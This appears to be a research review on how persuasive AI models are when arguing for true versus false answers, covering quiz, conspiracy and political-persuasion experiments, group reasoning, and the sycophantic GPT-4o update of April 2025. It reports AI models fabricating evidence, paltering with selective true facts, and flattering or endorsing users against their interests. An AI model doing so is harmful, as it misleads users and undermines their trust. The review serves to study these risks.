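Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Some took it alone. The others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who tried to steer them towards a randomly assigned answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer.

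| Persuader | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the truth | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

When Claude argued for the true answer, people chose it 82% of the time, and when Claude argued for the false answer, they chose it 45% of the time. The truth advantage was therefore about 37 points. But people who took the quiz alone already chose the true answer 40 points more often than the false one, so Claude's arguments slightly reduced that lead. Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders whether it argued for the true answer or the false one.

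Claude was more likely to correct a wrong answer by arguing for the truth than to spoil a right one by arguing for a falsehood. Without help, about 30% of people's answers would have been wrong, and Claude corrected roughly 41% of those. It spoiled roughly 22% of the answers that would have been right, which were about 70% of the total. Overall accuracy still didn't improve, because there were more than twice as many right answers to spoil as wrong answers to correct.

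A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 had similar results. The model raised people's accuracy from 75% to 84% when it argued for the correct answer and lowered it to 58% when it argued for a wrong one.

### Conspiracy theories that people were unsure about

True claims lose their persuasive advantage when listeners have no firm opinion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. Participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. Each then discussed the theory with an AI model that either promoted or debunked it, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-checker classified about 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

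The researchers ran four experiments. The first used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, the second used the ordinary version, and the third used the ordinary version with instructions to use only accurate arguments. The fourth compared four newer models. In every experiment except the third, the instructions allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Rise in belief after promotion | Fall in belief after debunking | False claims when promoting |
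|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |

When the models were free to lie, neither promotion nor debunking had a consistent advantage. In the first experiment, promotion moved beliefs 1.5 points further than debunking did (95% CI −1.0 to 4.0). This interval rules out a large truth advantage in average belief, at least for that model.

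People also did not think less of an AI that misled them. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it. They also found the AI promoting the theory less adversarial, perhaps because it was agreeing with suspicions they already had. However, the paper also reports that the ratings favoured debunking in a pooled analysis of all four experiments, which is hard to reconcile with its other results.

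The fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, behaved differently. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. This result is evidence about GPT-5.2's training, not about people's ability to resist a false argument.

### Where truth had an advantage

In the first experiment, debunking produced large changes in belief more often than promotion did, which the averages don't show. Debunking moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while promotion moved only 7% that far and more often produced small increases. Someone who moves from 55 to 68 is still unsure about the theory, but someone who moves from 55 to 15 has more or less abandoned it. Debunking may therefore have a greater effect on decisions that depend on whether someone accepts the theory.

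False beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the AI had promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard a theory debunked also received a correction, and the effect of the debunking persisted.

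These were good conditions for a correction. The correction came immediately, the researchers admitted the deception, and the second AI had the full transcript and the first AI's instructions. People who pick up a false belief from a chatbot outside an experiment will rarely get a correction like this.

The clearest advantage for truth was in what people said they would post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to publish it. After debunking, the percentage who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 points, and the percentage who would publish one opposing it rose by 22. After promotion by Claude or Grok, the percentage who would publish a supporting post rose by about 9 points, just short of statistical significance. Gemini's promotion had no reliable effect.

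Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they publish than about what they privately believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, a listener's caution can favour truth even when the arguments don't. But the participants didn't publish anything, and people may be less careful on a real social network than in a survey.

Telling the model to be accurate also favoured truth. Debunking remained about as effective, while the effect of promotion fell by roughly two thirds, partly because GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in 15% of the conversations. In these conversations, it often presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

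When GPT-4o followed the instruction to be accurate, its promotion still had 64% of the effect of ordinary promotion, so most of the effect didn't require lies. A model can mislead with true statements, which researchers call paltering, by mentioning only the suspicious facts, leaving out the context that explains them, or placing two true statements side by side to suggest a false connection. A fact-checker who examines each statement separately would find nothing wrong. The business school in Burkovskaya and Starkov's model misled people in the same way with true data about pay.

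### How confidence affects the truth advantage

Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested people with different degrees of confidence. They wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge that students got right only about half the time. For example, if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, on which day is it half as big as on day 10? The answer is day 9, but it is tempting to say day 5.

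Participants answered the questions, stated their confidence in each answer, and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

When an AI adviser disagreed with a participant, it persuaded the participant 81% of the time if it was right and 71% of the time if it was wrong. These figures exclude conversations in which the adviser's track record could have affected the comparison. The next table shows how the researchers' statistical model relates the difference to confidence.

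| Participant's initial confidence | Wrong participants who switched to the truth | Right participants who switched to a falsehood | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

Confidence protected people from persuasion much more when they were right than when they were wrong. People who are confidently right often know something they can check an argument against. People who are unsure may not, so a good argument for either answer can persuade them. This fits Costello and colleagues' finding that truth had no average advantage among uncertain participants. It also fits the quiz, in which persuaders changed a larger share of wrong answers to right than of right answers to wrong.

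Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People are also more likely to consult an AI about something they don't know, and the truth advantage was smallest in those cases.

The advantage of true answers seems to come from the conversation itself. In the third experiment, some participants got only a one-line hint giving the adviser's answer. Without feedback on earlier answers, 25% of the participants who disagreed with a true hint switched to its answer, compared with 32% for false hints. In full conversations, the figures were 81% for true answers and 48% for false ones. Discussing the question may have exposed contradictions that a bare answer would not.

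Some false answers were too difficult for the AI to defend. Across the experiments, AI advisers conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they argued for a true one. GPT-4.5 conceded in 54% of the conversations in which it had to argue for the wrong answer about sourdough. Removing the concessions from the main comparison made the overall truth advantage slightly smaller and left it just short of statistical significance, but the relationship with confidence remained.

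More capable or more obedient models may concede less. GPT-5 did not concede in any of its 702 conversations. Before testing it, the researchers had dropped the questions that led to the most concessions, but GPT-4.5 had conceded on some of the questions they kept.

### Human and AI persuaders

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers directly. On the final question, human advisers persuaded 65% of participants when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 persuaded 78% when arguing for the truth and 63% when arguing for a falsehood. The truth advantage was therefore 32 percentage points for human advisers and 15 for GPT-5, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

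If the difference is real, it may have more to do with lying than with truth. Human advisers had answered the questions beforehand. When they had to argue against their own answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the answer they defended was true and 26% of the time if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. People seem especially bad at defending something they believe is false, whether because they can't think of good arguments or because they feel uncomfortable.

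Listeners would lose a protection they have against other people if a speaker didn't have this handicap. GPT-5 was also more persuasive than the human advisers, so the result is compatible with Khan and colleagues' finding that a lone speaker's extra skill helps false answers more than true ones. But GPT-5 differed from the advisers in many ways besides skill, including knowledge of physics.

### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

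Listeners could protect themselves by noticing which advisers are often wrong. Jones and colleagues tested this by controlling the adviser's record in the first four conversations. In the third experiment, an AI adviser was either right all four times or wrong all four times. Half of the participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the other half never did.

The fifth conversation was about the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often the adviser succeeded.

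| Adviser's earlier record | Participants got feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was ten points more persuasive than one that had been right every time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feedback made people much more suspicious of the bad adviser but also more willing to believe the good one, which then talked two thirds of them out of a correct answer. A good record is useful evidence only if the adviser keeps behaving the same way.

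Feedback worked less well when people were unsure of their own answers. In the first experiment, the last conversation was about a question that participants had little confidence in answering. An adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them, compared with 95% for one that had been right four times. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%.

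Participants without feedback resisted many of the false arguments in the early conversations but didn't conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Perhaps they were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to blame the adviser for the disagreement. Even participants who recognized that an adviser was often wrong couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or trying to mislead them.

Liu and colleagues found more evidence of learning. Over the ten questions of their quiz, people's willingness to follow Claude fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but did not reliably fall when it argued for correct ones. People who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it also followed Claude less often afterwards.

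Several differences between the studies could explain this. Liu and colleagues' participants earned money for correct answers and had twice as many conversations. They also heard both true and false advice, so they could compare the two. Or people who stay confident against a persuader may simply be harder to persuade, although Liu and colleagues found no such pattern with human persuaders.

### What makes AI more persuasive, and less accurate

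All these experiments took the speaker's skill at persuasion as given. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what happens when developers try to increase that skill. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position. Most of these issues have no agreed correct answer, so the researchers checked the accuracy of the models' factual claims, not their conclusions.

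The preprint *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compares eight sets of instructions for a model. The most persuasive set, which told the model to focus on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was just told to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to begin by drawing out the listener's views, worked less well than just telling it to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

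The researchers also tried two kinds of training. In one, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the other, they trained a reward model to predict how far each reply would move the listener, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, a form of best-of-N.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
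|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| Picking replies with a reward model | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The instruction to concentrate on facts also lowered accuracy. Of the newer GPT-4o's claims, 62% were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

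Among open models given the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Greater general ability seems to have helped with both, whereas most changes that specifically increased persuasion reduced accuracy.

The false claims may have been a by-product of the extra persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, the share of its claims that were inaccurate rose by only 2.5 points, and the model did not become more persuasive. Because the increase was so small, this was a weak test of whether lying helps. Across the other conditions, though, false claims also added no persuasive effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model that has to supply many facts quickly may just make more mistakes.

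### The effect of sheer quantity

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI models, ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, argued for positions on British policy. The AI models were more persuasive than any of the human groups. The number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than any rhetorical technique did.

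The debaters took about a minute and a half to write each 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had practised against it. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its persuasive effect fell from about 14 points to about 10.

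Cutting two thirds of the claims removed less than a third of the effect, so later claims probably contribute less than earlier ones. The restriction also changed how long people waited and how much they read, among other things. But people's ratings of the AI fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned from it, which suggests that the loss of information mattered most.

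Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If people had given weight only to true claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

People also could barely tell when they were hearing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the speaker had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly related to false claims as to true ones.

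Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the effect of quantity, which their 2026 data can't distinguish:

- Each claim moves the listener a little further.
- A speaker who makes more claims is more likely to hit on one that the particular listener finds convincing. This would work like best-of-N, except that the listener does the selecting during the conversation.
- Listeners treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one.

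Results are mixed on whether a confident style also makes AI more persuasive. In the quiz experiment, Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than human persuaders did, which partly explained its advantage over them. In the 2026 experiments, AI used fewer such words than people did, and controlling for them didn't reduce its advantage. The difference may be due to the model or its instructions, since the models in the later experiments were told to rely on information.

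When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect didn't fade faster than the human persuaders' did, though one might have expected it to if people had been too overwhelmed to think about what they read.

### How many claims can inform and mislead at once

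The most persuasive conversations in the 2025 study contained 22.1 factual claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0% inaccurate. A listener in one of the most persuasive conversations therefore heard about 15 or 16 accurate claims and 6 or 7 inaccurate ones, compared with about 5 and 1 across all conditions. Such a listener might do better on a test of the true facts and also come away with more false beliefs.

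A conversation with no false claims can still mislead if the speaker chose the claims to support one side. Suppose a person with an afternoon to prepare can find 20 facts to support a true conclusion but only eight to support a false one. The number of facts is then a reasonable sign of which conclusion is true. If an AI can find 30 for either conclusion, the number is no longer a sign of which is true, but someone used to human speakers may still be impressed by it. In the economists' disclosure models, a suspicious listener asks what the speaker has left out, which is hard to do while reading 300 words at a time on an unfamiliar subject.

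How much a speaker gains from lying is less clear. In the 2025 study, permission to fabricate didn't make a model more persuasive. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, telling a model to be accurate made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, even in the conversations where it agreed to promote them.

The difference may come from the claims the speakers had to defend. A speaker can usually find plenty of genuine evidence for either side of a dispute about taxes or housing, so inventing more adds little. Genuine evidence that the moon landing was a hoax is much scarcer, so a speaker who can't lie has less evidence to offer. If this is right, requiring accuracy helps truth most where one side has little real evidence, and much less where both sides have a lot. But the instruction may also have made GPT-4o argue less forcefully, and Costello and colleagues' experiment can't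 separate that effect from the loss of false evidence.

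## When the correct answer wins among people who argue

In an ordinary discussion, everyone can make arguments and judge other people's. On some problems, one person with the right answer reliably convinces the whole group, while on others the group mostly adopts whatever the majority already thought. The main difference is demonstrability, the extent to which someone who finds the correct answer can show the others that it is correct.

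### What makes an answer demonstrable

The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis proposed four conditions for demonstrability in 1986. As Levine and Smith (2013) summarize them in *Group Cognition*, they are:

- The group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system for finding the answer.
- The group has enough information to find it with that system.
- At least one member knows the correct answer and is able and motivated to demonstrate it.
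- The other members can recognize a correct answer when someone presents it.

Few problems fully meet all four conditions, so demonstrability is a matter of degree. It also depends on who is arguing. An algebraic proof demonstrates nothing to someone who can't follow algebra, and people who disagree about values may not meet even the first condition.

Three rules describe how a group turns its members' initial answers into a joint one. Under "truth wins", the group adopts the correct answer if a single member proposes it, as usually happens with algebra problems. Under "truth-supported wins", the member with the correct answer needs one supporter. This is typical of vocabulary questions. Someone who knows that "enervate" means "weaken" can't prove it without a dictionary, but a second person who agrees makes it believable. Under "majority wins", the largest faction wins, as it often does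 in mock juries, where nobody can prove that a verdict is correct.

The table shows how often a group of five would be right under each rule if its members first answered independently.

| Rule | 20% of people know the answer | 60% of people know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Truth wins | 67% | 99% |
| Truth-supported wins | 26% | 91% |
| Majority wins | 6% | 68% |

*The more the merrier?* (Amir, Amir and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people recognize correct answers they had failed to find. Participants worked on two puzzles, each on a network of points. In one, they looked for a closed route that visits every point once. In the other, they looked for a move that would guarantee a win in a two-player game. Fewer than one in five people solved the hard version of either puzzle. Anyone can check a route by following it, but checking a move requires working through the opponent's possible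 replies.

| People who had failed to solve the puzzle | Accepted a correct solution | Accepted a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Route | 88% | 6% |
| Game | 36% | 55% |

On the game, these people were more likely to accept the wrong move than the right one. One of the two puzzles belongs to NP, the class that a single speaker can settle in Irving and colleagues' theory, and the other belongs to PSPACE, which a full debate can settle. But Amir and colleagues' participants had no opponent to show them the best reply to a bad move.

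The researchers then used these figures to simulate groups that vote without talking. Larger groups always did better on the route puzzle, but accuracy on the game peaked at 12 members and then fell. A group of 12 nearly always includes someone who has found the answer, so extra members mostly add votes from people who can't recognize it.

### The four-card problem

The best-known example of the correct answer winning is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose the cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, but no letter on its back could break the rule.

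In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil had students discuss the problem in small groups. In groups, 70–80% of the students solved it, compared with 10–20% of people working alone, according to *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014).

Groups did better than "truth wins" predicts. If one person in ten can solve the problem alone, only 41% of groups of five would include a solver. Some groups therefore probably worked out the answer together from partly correct ideas.

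Later experiments found smaller but still large gains. Success rose from 9% to 50% in a 2007 study by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu, and from 20% to 63% in a 2016 study led by Hugo Mercier. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues also asked managers, psychologists of reasoning and people in three countries to estimate the benefit of discussion on this problem, and every sample underestimated it.

### Arguments or confidence

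Trouche and colleagues first tested whether people with the right answer win only because they sound more certain. They gave 42 students three short mathematical puzzles with tempting wrong answers, then showed each student a printed argument from another participant, without any expression of confidence. Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they saw an argument for the right one. Students with the right answer saw an argument for the wrong one in 35 cases and never switched.

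The next experiment used a logic problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to know. After reading an argument like the one above, 39% of the people who had given that wrong answer switched. The more confident half were about as likely to switch as the less confident half.

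The researchers also changed the question so that the same argument was no longer valid, and only one of 26 people accepted it. This suggests people responded to the argument's logic rather than its wording.

In face-to-face groups, the share of students with the right answer to this problem rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups that included a solver adopted the correct answer, although in four of them the solver was not the most confident member. The researchers had excluded one other group, which rejected a solver's answer, because its members argued that "married" and "not married" might not cover everyone. Of the 55 students whose groups got the problem right, 31 then solved two new versions alone, so many had understood the argument rather than deferred to whoever made it.

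Other experiments suggest that confidence sometimes matters more. When Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek gave pairs of people easy mathematics problems in 1997, all 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, as did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. Trouche and colleagues found something similar among ten-year-olds. On two arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups with a solver got the right answer. On a third, about a collector who repeatedly trades a stamp, only 8 of 13 did, and confidence predicted the outcome about as well as correctness.

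A correct answer can also lose because nobody hears it. In *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, Aramovich and Larson (2013) found experimentally that a lone solver with little confidence may not speak up. They also point out that few studies have directly observed what groups say, so it is unclear how often solvers demonstrate their answers.

These results seem hard to reconcile with those of Jones and colleagues, whose AI advisers talked many people out of correct answers to similar puzzles. One difference is that the wrong arguments in Trouche and colleagues' experiments came from people who believed them, and nobody had optimized those arguments to persuade. The problems were also hard to solve by guessing, so the people who had the right answer usually understood why it was right. The experiments therefore show that the correct answer can win among people who are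 honestly trying to solve a problem, but not that the same people could resist a skilled persuader.

### Why judging might be easier than arguing

In 2011, Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber proposed an explanation called the argumentative theory, which holds that human reasoning evolved mainly to find arguments that convince other people and to evaluate the arguments they offer. A speaker gains by looking for reasons on one side, and can start with a weak one because listeners will object if they need something better. A listener gains by accepting good arguments and rejecting bad ones. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber say that people are "biased and lazy" when they produce reasons, but much more objective and demanding when they evaluate other people's.

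The theory predicts that people who reason alone will mostly find support for what they already believe. A group whose members all agree has the same problem, because nobody has a reason to look for flaws. When members disagree, each person's bias leads them to find the best case for their own view, and the others check it. Mercier therefore expects better results when opinions conflict more. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* adds that members need a common incentive, such as wanting the group to be right.

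The success of groups is only weak evidence for this theory. A solution to the four-card problem is easier to check than to find, so groups would beat individuals even if people judged their own arguments as strictly as everyone else's. Some philosophers accept that reasoning evolved for use in groups but think its purpose was to improve people's knowledge by dividing up the work of finding arguments and errors.

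A shared incentive may not be necessary either. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu had participants compete in auctions instead of discussing the four-card problem. They learned as much as people did in cooperative groups. The researchers attributed this to pooled information and to feedback from the payoffs, which judges don't normally get.

Groups also seem to be better at some kinds of evaluation than others. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso had Argentinian students judge whether conclusions followed from their premises. In a study of 239 students, groups did better than individuals overall but not significantly better at evaluating invalid arguments, such as "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers." If listeners judge other people's arguments strictly, discussion should help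 them catch this kind of mistake.

### When nobody can demonstrate the answer

When a group can't settle a question by demonstrating the answer, the members' starting opinions matter much more. People who lean the same way tend to become more extreme after talking to each other, an effect called group polarization. This may happen because they want to fit in or stand out as good members of the group, or because they hear new arguments that mostly support their side. A 1986 review by Daniel Isenberg found evidence for both explanations, with the exchange of arguments having the larger effect.

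Arguments can polarize a group without anyone reasoning badly. Suppose five people each know two reasons to build a road and one reason not to. The reasons in favour are all different, but the reason against is the same. After they share them, each person knows ten reasons in favour and only one against. They become much more confident that the road should be built, although the ten-to-one balance may only reflect which reasons they happened to know.

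In *Getting it right* (Burdea and Woon, 2025), groups of five students voted on whether statements about politics and general knowledge were true, and earned money when the majority was right. Some groups could chat online for up to three minutes before each vote. If discussion only strengthened existing opinions, it would help groups on questions that most people get right and hurt them on questions that most people get wrong, but the study found the opposite.

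| Questions | Correct individual votes: without → with chat | Correct group decisions: without → with chat |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% → 81% | 92% → 83% |
| Medium | 52% → 57% | 52% → 56% |
| Hard | 33% → 44% | 22% → 44% |

On easy questions, chatting seemed to make individual votes slightly more accurate but made the majority wrong more often. If five people are each right 81% of the time and vote independently, the majority is right 95% of the time. In the chat groups, the majority was right only 83% of the time, because members who had talked to each other tended to make the same mistakes. Something similar may explain why Carro and colleagues found that people judged AI debates better by voting than by discussing them. Burdea and Woon sorted the questions by difficulty using participants' initial beliefs, and they treat this analysis as exploratory.

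Discussion also usually improves numerical estimates, although people give extra weight to whoever sounds most confident. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes an experiment in which some groups learned to break an estimate into smaller ones. To estimate how many piano tuners work in a city, for example, a group could first estimate the number of pianos and how often each needs tuning. These groups were about a quarter of a standard deviation more accurate than groups that began by sharing their initial estimates. People who used the method alone didn't get the same benefit. Breaking up the estimate may have made the question more demonstrable, because members could explain what was wrong with a particular step.

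Groups can also fail because the decisive facts never come up. Suppose three people must choose between two job candidates. Anna has six strengths and Ben has four. Each person knows all four of Ben's strengths but only two of Anna's, and each knows a different two. All three start by preferring Ben, although together they know enough to see that Anna is better. Levine and Smith report that groups in this position tend to discuss facts everyone already knows, and so choose the weaker candidate. The tendency is weaker when researchers present the task as having a demonstrably correct answer.

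### Facts that one side wants to hide

An advocate for Anna would have had a reason to ask about all of her strengths. Courts that follow adversarial procedure use advocates this way. The opposing parties gather the evidence and question witnesses, while the judge mostly listens. Under inquisitorial procedure, the judge leads the investigation.

*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) compared how well the two procedures revealed hidden facts in the laboratory. The inquisitorial procedure revealed more when one party knew the damaging facts and the other had no idea of them, but the adversarial procedure did better when the other party had some hint of them. A plausible reason is that an opponent has the strongest motive to expose a hidden fact but must know what to ask.

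This experiment covers only part of what legal procedures do. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) point out that the few earlier comparisons took disputes as given and ignored trial costs, settlements and whether the procedure deters people from causing harm.

A court also has to decide how to combine the evidence each side selects. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) model an adversarial court that relies on each party's most favourable evidence and an inquisitorial one that averages a neutral sample. They find that neither is always better.

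For example, suppose the true damage in a case is $100,000, and experts' estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of $10,000. Each side hires four experts and shows the court only the most favourable estimate. On average, the claimant presents about $110,300 and the defendant about $89,700, so the midpoint matches the true damage. If the claimant can afford 16 experts, its best estimate rises to about $117,700 on average, and the midpoint rises to about $103,700.

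When copies of one AI model debate each other, neither has the advantage that a richer party would have, and each usually knows enough to ask about what the other leaves out. A person who questions a single AI system about an unfamiliar subject is more like the party with no hint of what the other side is leaving out.

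## What deployed AI systems show

Companies that sell AI assistants use customers' approval to train models and to decide which versions to release. Researchers can check approval against an answer key, but companies have no answer key for most of what customers ask, so they may not notice when customers prefer less accurate answers. OpenAI has described one such failure in unusual detail.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

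On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with more recent data and changes to memory.

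Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings have a weight of w in the total reward, the candid answer leads by

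0.1(1 − w) − 0.3w = 0.1 − 0.4w.

Training favours candour as long as w is below 25%. If w starts at zero, two changes that each add 15 percentage points seem harmless on their own, but together they raise w to 30%, and training then favours flattery.

Before OpenAI released the update, its tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly mention sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than a few testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

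By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to block future releases that have problems like this, even if they do well in user trials.

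The episode shows that users in a trial can approve of a model that its developer finds unacceptable within days. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal caused the problem. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second, three days later, it blamed several changes. Neither account compares versions of the model with and without the extra signal. A model can also become more flattering without becoming less accurate, and neither account reports whether the accuracy of its factual answers fell.

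User feedback, which OpenAI monitored after the release, also helped to expose the problem. In its first account, OpenAI said it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A compliment may please someone the first time and annoy them by the tenth, but a rating of a single answer doesn't capture that change.

### How often models side with their users

GPT-4o was an extreme case of a common tendency. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 released models endorsed what users had done or planned to do.

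| What the model responded to | People who endorsed the action | Models that endorsed it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 descriptions of harmful actions | – | 47% |

According to the paper's abstract, AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, but that figure is a difference in percentage points. In a chart in The Decoder, the models are 38 to 55 points above humans for advice, so on average they endorsed the user's action more than twice as often as people did.

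These rates include only responses that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, which a typical model gave to 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. The models therefore often avoided taking a position, and when they took one, they rarely rejected the user's action. The Reddit figure is harder to interpret because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts in which the community had blamed the poster. A model that chose between the two verdicts at random would have sided with the poster 50% of the time without any bias towards users.

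They then tested how people respond to such answers. About 1,600 participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. Another 800 discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model that did one or the other. The endorsing model sided with users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were also about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet across the experiments, people rated the endorsing answers 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the model 6–9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't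 reduce its influence.

A developer who trained on these quality ratings would reward the answers that made people most confident they had been right, including in disputes where most outsiders thought they were wrong. But the model either endorsed people's behaviour or disapproved of it, with no neutral condition for comparison, so the ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism more than a liking for flattery.

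### How much flattery users want

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that users don't always want more sycophancy. The researchers gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or forecast a share price. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting with an AI model. In some chats, the researchers had told the model to be more sycophantic than usual.

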